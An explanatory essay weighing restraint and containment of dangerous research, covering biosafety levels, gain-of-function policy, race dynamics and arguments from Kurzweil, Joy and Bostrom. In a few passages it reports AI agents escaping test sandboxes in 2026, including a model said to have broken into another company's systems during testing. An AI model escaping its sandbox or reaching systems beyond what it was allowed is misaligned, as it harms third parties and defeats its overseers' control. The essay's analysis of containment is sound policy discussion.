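# Can dangerous biological and AI research be restrained? The arguments and the record of containment laboratories

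## What restraint and containment mean, and how success is judged

Some biological experiments and some artificial intelligence (AI) development could harm people far from the laboratory if they went wrong. Societies can deal with such work through restraint or containment. Restraint means not doing the work, or doing it later or more slowly, by choice or because a rule requires it. Containment means doing it behind barriers that keep its products from reaching the outside world. Biologists have practised both since at least the 1970s, and AI companies now face the same choice. The question is whether dangerous research can be stopped, slowed or safely contained, and with what drawbacks.

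H5N1 bird flu can kill people, but it does not normally spread through the air between people. *A Plea for Caution* describes how two research groups made viruses with H5N1 genes that did spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. According to *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, such experiments aim to learn in advance how a natural strain might become more dangerous. The main public health fear is that the altered virus gets out by accident and starts a pandemic, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

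In the AI case, a company trains an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Defenders want that skill so they can fix the weaknesses, and intruders want it so they can break in. To find out how capable the system is, the company has to let it attack something, usually a mock network isolated from real ones. If the isolation is imperfect, the system can reach other people's computers, as happened at AI companies in 2026.

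### The four biosafety levels

Biology has a graded scale of containment, which in the United States runs from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. The table is based on *Biosafety Levels* and *Biosafety Level Requirements*, two guides from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department.

| Level | What the laboratory handles | Example of work | Main precautions |
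|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Organisms that do not regularly cause disease in healthy adults | Students growing a harmless strain of *E. coli* | Lab coats and gloves, an open bench, a sink, a door |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate risk if a worker inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Studying *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for anything that splashes or makes a mist, equipment to sterilise waste |
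| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause lethal infection | Research on the bacteria that cause plague or anthrax | All infectious work in cabinets, air that flows inward, two interlocked doors, medical checks on staff |
| BSL-4 | Agents that cause life-threatening disease, with a high risk of airborne infection in the laboratory and usually no vaccine or treatment | Research on Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving, a separate building or isolated zone |

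Institutions have some discretion in applying the scale. They assign each project a level after a risk assessment of the organism, the procedures and the available treatments. The national manual behind the scale, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, not a regulation.

A high biosafety level also doesn't mean that an organism could cause a pandemic. Anthrax requires BSL-3 precautions because it can kill a worker who inhales it, but it does not normally pass from person to person. Seasonal flu spreads very easily between people, yet laboratories handle it at BSL-2. The same level can also cover quite different activities. Emma Ross and David Harper of the policy institute Chatham House point out in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) that BSL-3 includes many clinical diagnostic laboratories as well as large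 research laboratories doing potentially high-consequence experiments. An accident rate for "BSL-3 laboratories" therefore averages over very unequal risks.

### Gain-of-function research

In its widest sense, gain-of-function research covers any experiment in which an organism acquires a new or stronger trait. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* distinguishes a narrower class, "gain-of-function research of concern", which scientists can expect to produce a pathogen that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, with risk to humans. In *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021) found no single definition that the scientific community widely accepts. They write that the policy use of the term began with the H5N1 experiments and later spread to work on coronaviruses.

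The choice of definition can decide an argument about gain-of-function research. Under the wide meaning, a defender can credit the research with vaccines that use a harmless virus to carry a piece of a dangerous one. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* calls that example a red herring, since nobody feared that such a vaccine would cause a pandemic. A critic who uses the wide meaning wrongly casts suspicion on ordinary laboratory biology.

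Only a small share of research appears to be dangerous in the narrow sense. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched PubMed and found nearly 20,100 papers that mention "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After several rounds of sorting by machine and by human readers, 145 of them, or about 0.7 per cent, appeared dangerous. The search could miss dangerous experiments described without that phrase, so 145 is not a count of all such work. But *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar view from a workshop whose members held varied opinions, which put research of concern at a very small fraction of all biological research. A rule against such research could, in principle, leave nearly all of biology alone.

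Drafting such a rule is harder. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies a two-part test. An experiment is "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also result in significant negative consequences for society. The seven outcomes are:

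- more harmful effects from the biological agent
- weaker immunity to the agent, or a less effective vaccine against it
- resistance to treatment or prevention, or an ability to evade detection
- greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination
- a change in the hosts or tissues that the agent infects
- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

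The phrase about consequences for society matters a great deal, because virologists often alter the host range of a virus for routine reasons, such as getting it to grow in laboratory mice. Nine days after the policy appeared, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the policy's broad definitions could shut down research the country needs against infectious disease. The society supports oversight in general but disagrees with which research the policy covers.

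### Frontier models, agents and sandboxes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model loses that status once developers have built better ones. Developers produce these models by training, which is a long calculation on specialised chips. The amount of calculation, called training compute, is a rough measure of the effort.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running a program, reading the result, visiting a website and deciding what to try next. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a program from outside systems, roughly like the sealed room in a biological laboratory. An agent can escape a sandbox without copying itself anywhere, as long as its actions take effect outside. The comparison with biology is limited because an agent pursuing a task may try one route after another until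 something works, while a virus does not search for a way out.

### Forms of restraint

Restraint comes in several strengths, which differ in how much freedom they leave to someone who wants to go ahead.

Publication limits restrict research the least. The experiment still takes place, but scientists or journals withhold some details so that fewer people can repeat it. The 2026 US policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts describing potentially dangerous work. The organism already exists by the time an editor receives the manuscript, so a publication limit does nothing to prevent an accident in the laboratory that made it.

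In a voluntary pause, researchers agree among themselves to stop. If they name an end date or conditions for starting again, the pause is a moratorium. Biologists called one on some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. Nobody can punish a scientist who ignores such a call, though colleagues and employers may apply pressure.

A funding condition restrains research by withholding money. Under its new policy, the U.S. Government will not pay for dangerous gain-of-function research, and institutions or scientists that break the rules can lose eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report dangerous work that others fund, while those that take none are only strongly encouraged to follow equivalent procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by US entities would need further legislation.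 A funding condition would restrain frontier AI development even less, because companies largely pay for that work out of revenue and investment.

A licensing requirement applies regardless of who funds the work. The nearest American example in biology is the select agent programme, which covers a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under two laws of 2002, any institution, laboratory or company that possesses, uses or transfers them must register with the federal government, according to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. However, the programme mainly controls materials, and a scientist can start with an unlisted organism and make it more dangerous.

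A national ban makes the work illegal for everyone in a country, including privately funded groups, but it does not apply in other countries. A verified treaty goes further because several states agree not to do the work and accept some means of checking on one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate for this purpose, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable system. The Biological Weapons Convention also prohibits weapons, not risky research with a peaceful aim.

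This ranking describes only formal strength. A pause that every leading laboratory respects may prevent more experiments than an unenforced ban, and Ross and Harper warn against adding regulation where it is likely to go unenforced. The ranking also doesn't measure breadth, since a treaty could cover a single experiment while a voluntary pause could cover a whole field.

Restraint and containment often appear in the same rule, as when a licence allows an experiment only at BSL-4. It still helps to distinguish them, because they fail in different ways. Restraint fails if someone does the work anyway, while containment fails if the products of the work, including knowledge, get out. A laboratory can keep every virus particle inside its walls and still publish instructions for making the virus in a journal article. The problem is greater in AI, because anyone who obtains a copy of a trained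 model can run it outside the company's barriers.

### Measures of success

People who ask whether a moratorium "worked" often have different results in mind. There are five to distinguish:

- The work is never done. This is the most demanding standard and the hardest to demonstrate, because it requires a judgement about what scientists would otherwise have done.
- The work is delayed. Delay has value if people use the time, for instance to develop a vaccine or a better method of testing. A delay in which nothing else changes mostly moves the risk to a later date.
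- Fewer actors do it. Two laboratories working with a dangerous virus offer fewer chances for an accident than twenty, other things being equal.
- The work is done more safely, with better barriers or with a less dangerous substitute, such as a weakened strain.
- The work moves elsewhere, to another country, another funder or a less visible place. This is displacement, and it usually counts against a restriction.

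Displacement can look like success within the country that imposes a rule. In both cases, grants and papers stop, and national statistics suggest that the work has ended. Only evidence from other countries and from private funders can show whether it has moved elsewhere.

Some simple arithmetic connects these results. For rare accidents,

expected escapes = laboratory-years × chance of an escape per laboratory-year,

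where a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. Restraint reduces the number of laboratory-years, and containment reduces the chance of an escape in each. Displacement can raise that chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world spends 100 laboratory-years on some experiment, and that a ban ends 80 of them and drives the other 20 to places where an escape is five times as likely. The expected number of escapes does not change at all, because 20 × 5 = 100. If those places are only twice as risky, the ban cuts expected escapes by 60 per cent. Whether a leaky ban is worth having thus depends on how much work it really ends and on the safety of the places that take up the rest. The sum also leaves out what the research would have taught, and how bad an escape would be.

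### Two readings of the containment record

Ross and Harper found that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens still have accidents regularly, despite stricter controls, and that avoidable human error causes most of them. People on opposite sides of the debate cite this record.

Those who want to stop the most dangerous work argue that containment sometimes fails. Many accidents happen because trained people skip a step or mishandle a sample, so better engineering alone is unlikely to end them, and no institution can remove human error entirely. A single worker infected with a potential pandemic pathogen might be enough to start an outbreak, so they conclude that the only dependable protection is not to create the pathogen.

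People who doubt that bans can work start from the same human failings. They argue that a laboratory is about the easiest place to enforce a rule, because it is one building with one employer, and its trained staff risk their own health if they don't comply. If people cannot follow safety rules there, a worldwide ban will also be broken, since it has to bind rival governments and companies that would gain by cheating.

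Both inferences are weaker than they sound. Ross and Harper accept that the chance of an accident cannot fall to zero, but they think better reporting, training and risk assessment could reduce it considerably. Anyone who argues that the work should stop because barriers leak must also show that the remaining risk is too large. That is plausible for a virus that could spread worldwide, but much less so for one that would infect a single worker and go no further.

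The frequency of mistakes, such as a technician putting on the wrong protective equipment, is poor evidence of how often governments would decide to run forbidden programmes. The argument against bans treats these two kinds of failure as the same. Some breaches of a ban would be accidental, and the US policy provides for them by requiring a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research to halt it at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The sceptics are more convincing when they make the more modest claim that rules everyone in a laboratory supports should be easier to keep than rules some parties resent.

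The two kinds of leak also differ in their consequences. A ban that half the world ignores may still prevent experiments in the other half, whereas one leak of a highly transmissible virus could undo years of careful containment. A partial ban on AI research may achieve less, because one developer who ignores it can distribute the finished model to everyone else.

The debate divides into three positions. Opponents of halts argue that bans and moratoria mostly fail, or do more harm than the research they prevent would. Advocates of a stop believe some work is so dangerous that nobody should do it, however well it is contained. Others would let most of the research continue, but under strong containment, with oversight from outside the institution, and slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

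## The case that halting research fails or does harm

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, whose products might one day copy themselves out of control. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) with most of the arguments that opponents of halts still use. He accepted the danger, and expected ordinary biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought giving up broad fields would fail to prevent this and would do harm of its own.

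Opponents of halting research make four independent arguments. They say that rivals will continue, that restricted work will move elsewhere or go underground, that society will lose cures and defences, and that enforcement will require intolerable surveillance.

All four arguments are stronger against broad bans than against narrow ones, and Kurzweil accepted some narrow ones, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, he supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that asked researchers not to build machines that could reproduce in a natural environment. He wrote that he and Joy agreed that technology should advance but differed over the "granularity" of what to give up.

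### Rivals continue

Kurzweil argued that competition makes technological progress an economic necessity, so abandoning it would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". An open letter later asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) repeated his point in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, explaining that he had not signed the letter, partly because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not.

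The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave the idea a more general form, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will eventually be obtained. Bostrom argues that a neglected capability does not stay difficult, because researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route very easy. The conjecture still applies when one line of research is banned, because science elsewhere carries on.

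Bostrom wrote that the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited effort, or if people could develop a technology but never do. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not predict when a capability will arrive. Bostrom accepted that funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner than others, that the order of their arrival may affect the outcome, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture is therefore an argument against expecting a ban to prevent a discovery forever, but not against using one to delay it by thirty years.

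US President Donald Trump has made a political case against slowing AI development. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no details.

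Over the summer, Trump moved from considering controls on AI to rejecting government limits and supporting voluntary checks by companies. He was considering controls in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing (Sinkewicz, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, 2026). By September 29 he was promising that he would "never stifle" AI and describing a race with no "second place" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Later that day he announced a voluntary accord under which companies would accept internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

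A small calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows when it makes sense to race. Two actors each decide whether to proceed with some research. An actor who proceeds gains 10 but also adds a probability p of an accident in which everyone loses 100, which lowers everyone's expected result by 100p. If both stop, both get 0.

| Added risk p | One proceeds alone | Both proceed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
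| 2% | 8 for the one who proceeds, −2 for the other | 6 each | Both proceed, and both are better off than if they had stopped |
| 7% | 3 for the one who proceeds, −7 for the other | −4 each | Each proceeds, though both would prefer a joint stop |
| 12% | −2 for the one who proceeds, −12 for the other | −14 each | Each stops, whatever the other does |

Proceeding changes an actor's own result by 10 − 100p, whatever the other does, so it is a gain when p is below 10 per cent. If both proceed, each gets 10 − 200p, which is negative when p is above 5 per cent. A halt would therefore make both actors worse off if p is below 5 per cent. Between 5 and 10 per cent, each gains by proceeding, although both would do better if both stopped. Above 10 per cent, each does better by stopping, even without an agreement.

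The prediction that rivals will continue is correct at both 2 and 7 per cent. At 2 per cent it is a good reason to go ahead, but at 7 per cent it is a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can trust. Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 letter, told The Guardian that many company leaders privately wanted a pause but were "trapped" by competition. If he described them accurately, they believed they were in the middle range.

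Nobody knows p, so each actor must rely on its own estimate. Suppose p is 12 per cent but one company believes it is 3 per cent. The company proceeds alone because it expects a gain of 7, but its true expected result is a loss of 2, and its rival's is a loss of 12. Better evidence about the risk would be enough to stop the company. An actor can also overestimate the risk and give up a real benefit.

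Much of the disagreement between Trump and Amodei is about how likely the dangers are. Trump said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the industry's warnings "a hoax", while Amodei expects that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. Someone who accepted Amodei's estimate could agree with Trump about Chinese competition and still want a joint stop.

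According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote instead that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission, and he suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. In the example, his advice works above 10 per cent, but at 7 per cent a company that stops alone gives up 3 and remains exposed to its rival's accidents.

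The example so far leaves out the harm of losing the race, which worries Trump most. Suppose an actor who stops while the other proceeds loses a further 5. It will then keep racing against an active rival until p reaches 15 per cent. Between 10 and 15 per cent, each actor would keep to a joint stop if it trusted the other to do so, but would race if it expected the other to race. Both still do better under a joint stop than a joint race whenever p is above 5 per cent. A strong belief that the winner takes all therefore makes a race more likely and widens the range of p in which both sides would gain from a reliable agreement.

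With ten actors instead of two, all would prefer a joint stop once p exceeds 1 per cent, but it would be much harder to arrange. Moffit and Redfield write in *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic* (2026) that more than 120 laboratories in 30 countries had carried out viral gain-of-function research, though not necessarily of the dangerous kind.

But rivals do not always continue. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, points to mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Scientists published their concerns about it in 2024, before anyone could make such a microbe, and US policy now prohibits the work in the public sector. Wain-Hobson notes that the scientists faced no strong institutional opposition. Nobody stood to lose much by stopping, so the gain in the example would be far below 10.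 The case is also only two years old, so it can't refute a conjecture about the long run.

### Restricted work moves or goes underground

Kurzweil also warned that abandoning broad areas of technology would push them underground, where development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Less responsible people, such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

In *Can we halt research?*, a newspaper column about the 2023 letter, the economist Daniel Sutter worries that a halt would push research to other countries. The Obama administration halted some gain-of-function research in 2014, and Sutter suggests that the work may have shifted from highly competent American laboratories to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had documented safety problems. He presents this as a possible consequence of the halt if the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak.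 Even a proven leak would not establish this without evidence that the American halt led scientists in Wuhan to do something they would not have done anyway.

Research that moves abroad faces fewer obstacles than research that goes underground. A laboratory in another country can recruit openly, buy equipment and publish. A secret group has trouble with all three, although a government can hide a great deal, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A terrorist monopoly on the research is less plausible, because small groups depend heavily on what others have published. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that knowledge from gain-of-function experiments could reach someone trying to make a virus for bioterrorism. Halting the open work would deprive such a person of new methods.

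The best example for this side is cryptography, the science of secret codes. In the 1970s and early 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to control the field. It denied funding to researchers, classified some results after the fact, and used export law to limit the encryption companies could put in their products.

The controls worked for a while. In the 1980s the agency gave up classifying research because an international community of cryptographers had formed outside its control. American researchers could get little money for studying how to break block ciphers, a common kind of encryption, and that research moved to Europe and Asia. Export controls lasted longer because American companies dominated the computer industry. The controls kept Microsoft from building encryption into Windows for over a decade, but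 foreign firms sold encryption products instead. In the 1990s, as the internet spread, the government gave up controlling the software.

Displacement occurred here even though the government had unusual power over the industry. There was also substantial delay. Whether a similar ban on pathogens or AI would have the same results depends on how closely they resemble encryption software.

Anyone with an ordinary computer can write, test and copy encryption software, and can send it abroad in seconds. A published encryption method is nearly the finished product, but a scientist with a published method for altering a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Banks and software companies also wanted encryption because it protected them and their customers, while an enhanced flu virus has no comparable market and endangers its makers first. Genetic sequences travel as easily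 as code, so the comparison with encryption fits biological information better than biological experiments.

Large computing clusters are even harder to move unnoticed. Sutter points out that training a system like GPT-4 takes enormous computing power, energy and expertise, which only a few laboratories had, so checking compliance with a ban is at least plausible. He adds that developers might evade a ban by combining many scattered computers. Once training is over, though, the finished model is a file, and the experience with cryptography is a much better guide.

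### A halt forfeits cures, defences and safety knowledge

Kurzweil asked whether society should tell millions of cancer patients that it was cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He listed human insulin and better AIDS treatments among the benefits already achieved. Czopek (2026), in *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?*, also credits gain-of-function research with a role in developing recombinant insulin, which genetically altered microbes produce. These are good arguments against banning genetic engineering, but a ban on making pathogens more dangerous would not affect insulin production.

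W. Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk and decision-making, wrote *The US needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics* in response to the new US policy against dangerous gain-of-function research. The article appeared in the Baltimore Sun on August 16, 2026. Lipkin and Fischhoff argue that to detect, prevent and treat potentially pandemic diseases, scientists need to know how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent. They list lethal outbreaks of mpox, Andes hantavirus and Bundibugyo virus (a relative of Ebola virus) since May 2023, and expect more, whether from nature, laboratory leaks or "evildoers". Wain-Hobson quotes the article at length to rebut it.

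They also defend the existing safeguards. They write that American scientists who propose such work must already show great benefits and submit rigorous safety plans for expert review, and that these scientists have a personal reason to be careful because they would be among the first people exposed. They warn that a halt is hard to reverse: "Once labs close, the science dies." Staff disperse, equipment decays and specimens die. If that is right, a two-year moratorium could set a field back by much more than two years.

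Others who work in infectious disease share the concern. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, says that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in facilities and training than prohibit research.

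Wain-Hobson replies by asking for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research, as distinct from the ordinary kind, that helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He also argues that the 2011 bird flu experiments did not need a dangerous virus, because the researchers could have selected a harmless strain that spread easily and still shown that such viruses can adapt to spread between people. Lipsitch describes the defenders' argument that laboratory results show what nature might do, but he doubts that the changes found in a particular virus will generalise.

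These replies rightly put the burden of proof on those who claim a benefit from the riskiest experiments. Wain-Hobson goes too far when he puts the public benefit at zero, since the lack of an example doesn't prove there is no benefit. He is also too quick to call the loss of expertise irrelevant. A laboratory may use the same staff for ordinary and dangerous work, and a rule against the dangerous work could stop both if officials interpret its definition broadly.

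Outsiders have trouble judging how rigorous the existing reviews are. In 2026 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the health department publish key information about its risk reviews of pathogen research, including the steps taken to reduce risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. Lipkin himself wants more rules in some respects, and proposed in a newspaper article that funders and scientific journals everywhere require proof that researchers meet global safety standards (Lipkin, 2025).

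A halt to AI research would also hold back knowledge about AI safety. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposed six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023). Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* argues that people learn to control a technology by trial and error, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on releasing less powerful versions first so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right". In the same article, the economist Robin Hanson says it makes little sense to design controls before anyone knows how future systems will fail.

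Trial and error works well when people can recover from the errors. Researchers could also apply it to existing models during a pause, although a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessors did not. Hanson's point is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because AI agents have since broken out of their tests and developers now have actual failures to study.

*Reason* also lists failed predictions of doom, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were three to one against humans surviving to the end of the century. Those odds left a one-in-four chance of survival, so he was not necessarily wrong. The list gives better reason to distrust confident forecasts, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s.

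Kurzweil expected defences to keep up if research continued. His example was the computer virus, which he estimated did damage worth much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but thought people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. Even an intense response may not be enough, because a software company can send out a repair within hours and users can restore lost files, whereas a new vaccine takes months and cannot help people who have already died.

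### Enforcement would need intolerable surveillance

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, his own reply to Joy, the philosopher Max More asked how anyone could prevent every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on a technology, when states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and wrote that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Sutter similarly argues that a ban seems to require control over every person and facility capable of the research, which could be very authoritarian.

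The objection grows stronger as tools become cheaper. Inspectors can visit a few dozen specialised laboratories without intruding on the rest of the population. If any college laboratory could make a dangerous pathogen, as Kurzweil expected, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

But allowing the research does not avoid surveillance. Kurzweil, who opposed broad bans, wanted regulators to oversee the new technologies and wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance against their misuse. He mentioned that intelligence agencies already scanned phone calls automatically for particular words. If research makes a weapon easy to build, governments will want to monitor everyone who could build it. Halting the research early, while only a few groups have the skill, might therefore require less intrusion than allowing it and policing its misuse later.

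How intrusive a ban must be also depends on where governments apply it. Lipkin's standards for funders and journals involve no spying on private life, though they would not reach a group that needs neither grants nor publications. Nuclear weapons are also a less clear failure of control than More suggested. They spread, but only nine states have them, and restrictions on materials and inspections of facilities have helped to limit the number without surveillance of whole populations.

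Kurzweil also described a technical alternative called the broadcast architecture. In this design, a self-copying machine does not carry its own instructions and has to get them from a secure central server, so the operator can refuse to supply them. Natural organisms carry their own genetic instructions, so the design can't work for an ordinary virus. An AI company has similar control as long as its model runs only on the company's servers.

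## The case that some research must be stopped

People who want to end some research altogether usually reason in four steps:

1. The worst outcome of the work is irreversible, and would fall mostly on people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Containment is imperfect, so the chance of that outcome is never zero.
3. Safer work can supply most of the benefit.
4. Therefore nobody should do the dangerous work, however good the laboratory.

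The first two steps are not enough. A hospital laboratory that tests blood during an Ebola outbreak also runs some risk of an accident, and nobody proposes to close it. The third step limits the argument to work that society can do without. If safer research would deliver 90 per cent of what a dangerous experiment promises, all of the experiment's extra risk must be weighed against only the remaining 10 per cent.

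Lipsitch raised the issue of consent in *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent* (Scientific American, 2015). He accepts that a few people may be infected, and even die, in the course of necessary science, but argues that experiments with potential pandemic pathogens are different because they "place the world's population at risk". Laboratory workers choose their jobs, and voters have some say over their own country's rules, but no government can accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries. Lack of consent alone isn't enough reason to stop research, since every driver imposes a small risk on strangers. It matters more when the possible harm is greater and the people exposed to it gain less.

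### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, whose proposal Kurzweil was answering, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because their products can copy themselves, so one machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He noted that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, but feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies.

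Joy considered two alternatives to giving up the research. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might face the same dangers there. A defensive shield might be as dangerous as the threat. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed protective machines that would work as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking what it was meant to protect. He concluded that people should limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

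His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. This reasoning applies to any research whose results are hard to keep secret. It is less persuasive to leaders who expect a lasting advantage from being first, as Trump does with AI.

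Joy took a warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for the work, yet the project's scientific leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for continuing. Joy thinks momentum kept the project going. If he is right, the time to stop a line of research is before a large organisation depends on it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

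Joy didn't say exactly what makes a discovery too dangerous. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

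- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake
- people have diverse motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

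Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning nuclear physics in that world would probably fail, because banned researchers would guess the secret and foreign scientists would find it independently. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the research. He also describes a biological version, in which a single group of five moderately skilled people could spend a year making an agent that could kill billions.

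Other black balls could cause disaster without anyone intending harm. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the yield. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

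Castle Bravo is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in a hundred. The possible error adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the figure in the analysis, and a laboratory can't reduce that added risk just by making the calculation more precise.

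Bostrom supports giving up particular lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would make bombs much easier to build. He would also slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. He calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", because it would require an end to invention almost everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

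Opponents of halts can also draw on Bostrom's paper. If a danger persists and no defence appears, he sees no general solution except extremely effective policing and global governance, and he imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck.

### Pathogens: a narrow class with little benefit

The biological argument depends mostly on the third step, that safer work can replace the dangerous experiments. In *Pandemic influenza viruses*, Wain-Hobson (2013) examined the benefits researchers claimed for making bird flu spread between ferrets.

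One claimed benefit was prediction. Wain-Hobson replied that such an experiment produces whatever the researchers select for, so they get a dangerous virus if they keep taking it from severely ill ferrets and a mild one if they take it from ferrets without symptoms. Neither result shows which path a virus will follow in nature, and nobody can ethically test the result on people. He therefore called the experiments unfalsifiable. That goes too far, because repeated failure to make the virus spread would have been some evidence that it could not adapt to mammals. But he is right that one successful route in ferrets is weak evidence of the most likely route in humans.

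He was equally doubtful that the research would help with vaccines and drugs. Manufacturers try to match a flu vaccine to the strain in circulation, and the changes that adapt a bird virus to humans would probably alter the parts that a vaccine targets. Scientists can test drugs on natural strains. He proposed instead taking mutations already common in natural viruses, putting them into a reference strain and testing whether it spreads through the air. This keeps the work closer to real threats, but it could also produce a more transmissible virus, so even a leading critic's alternative would need case-by-case review.

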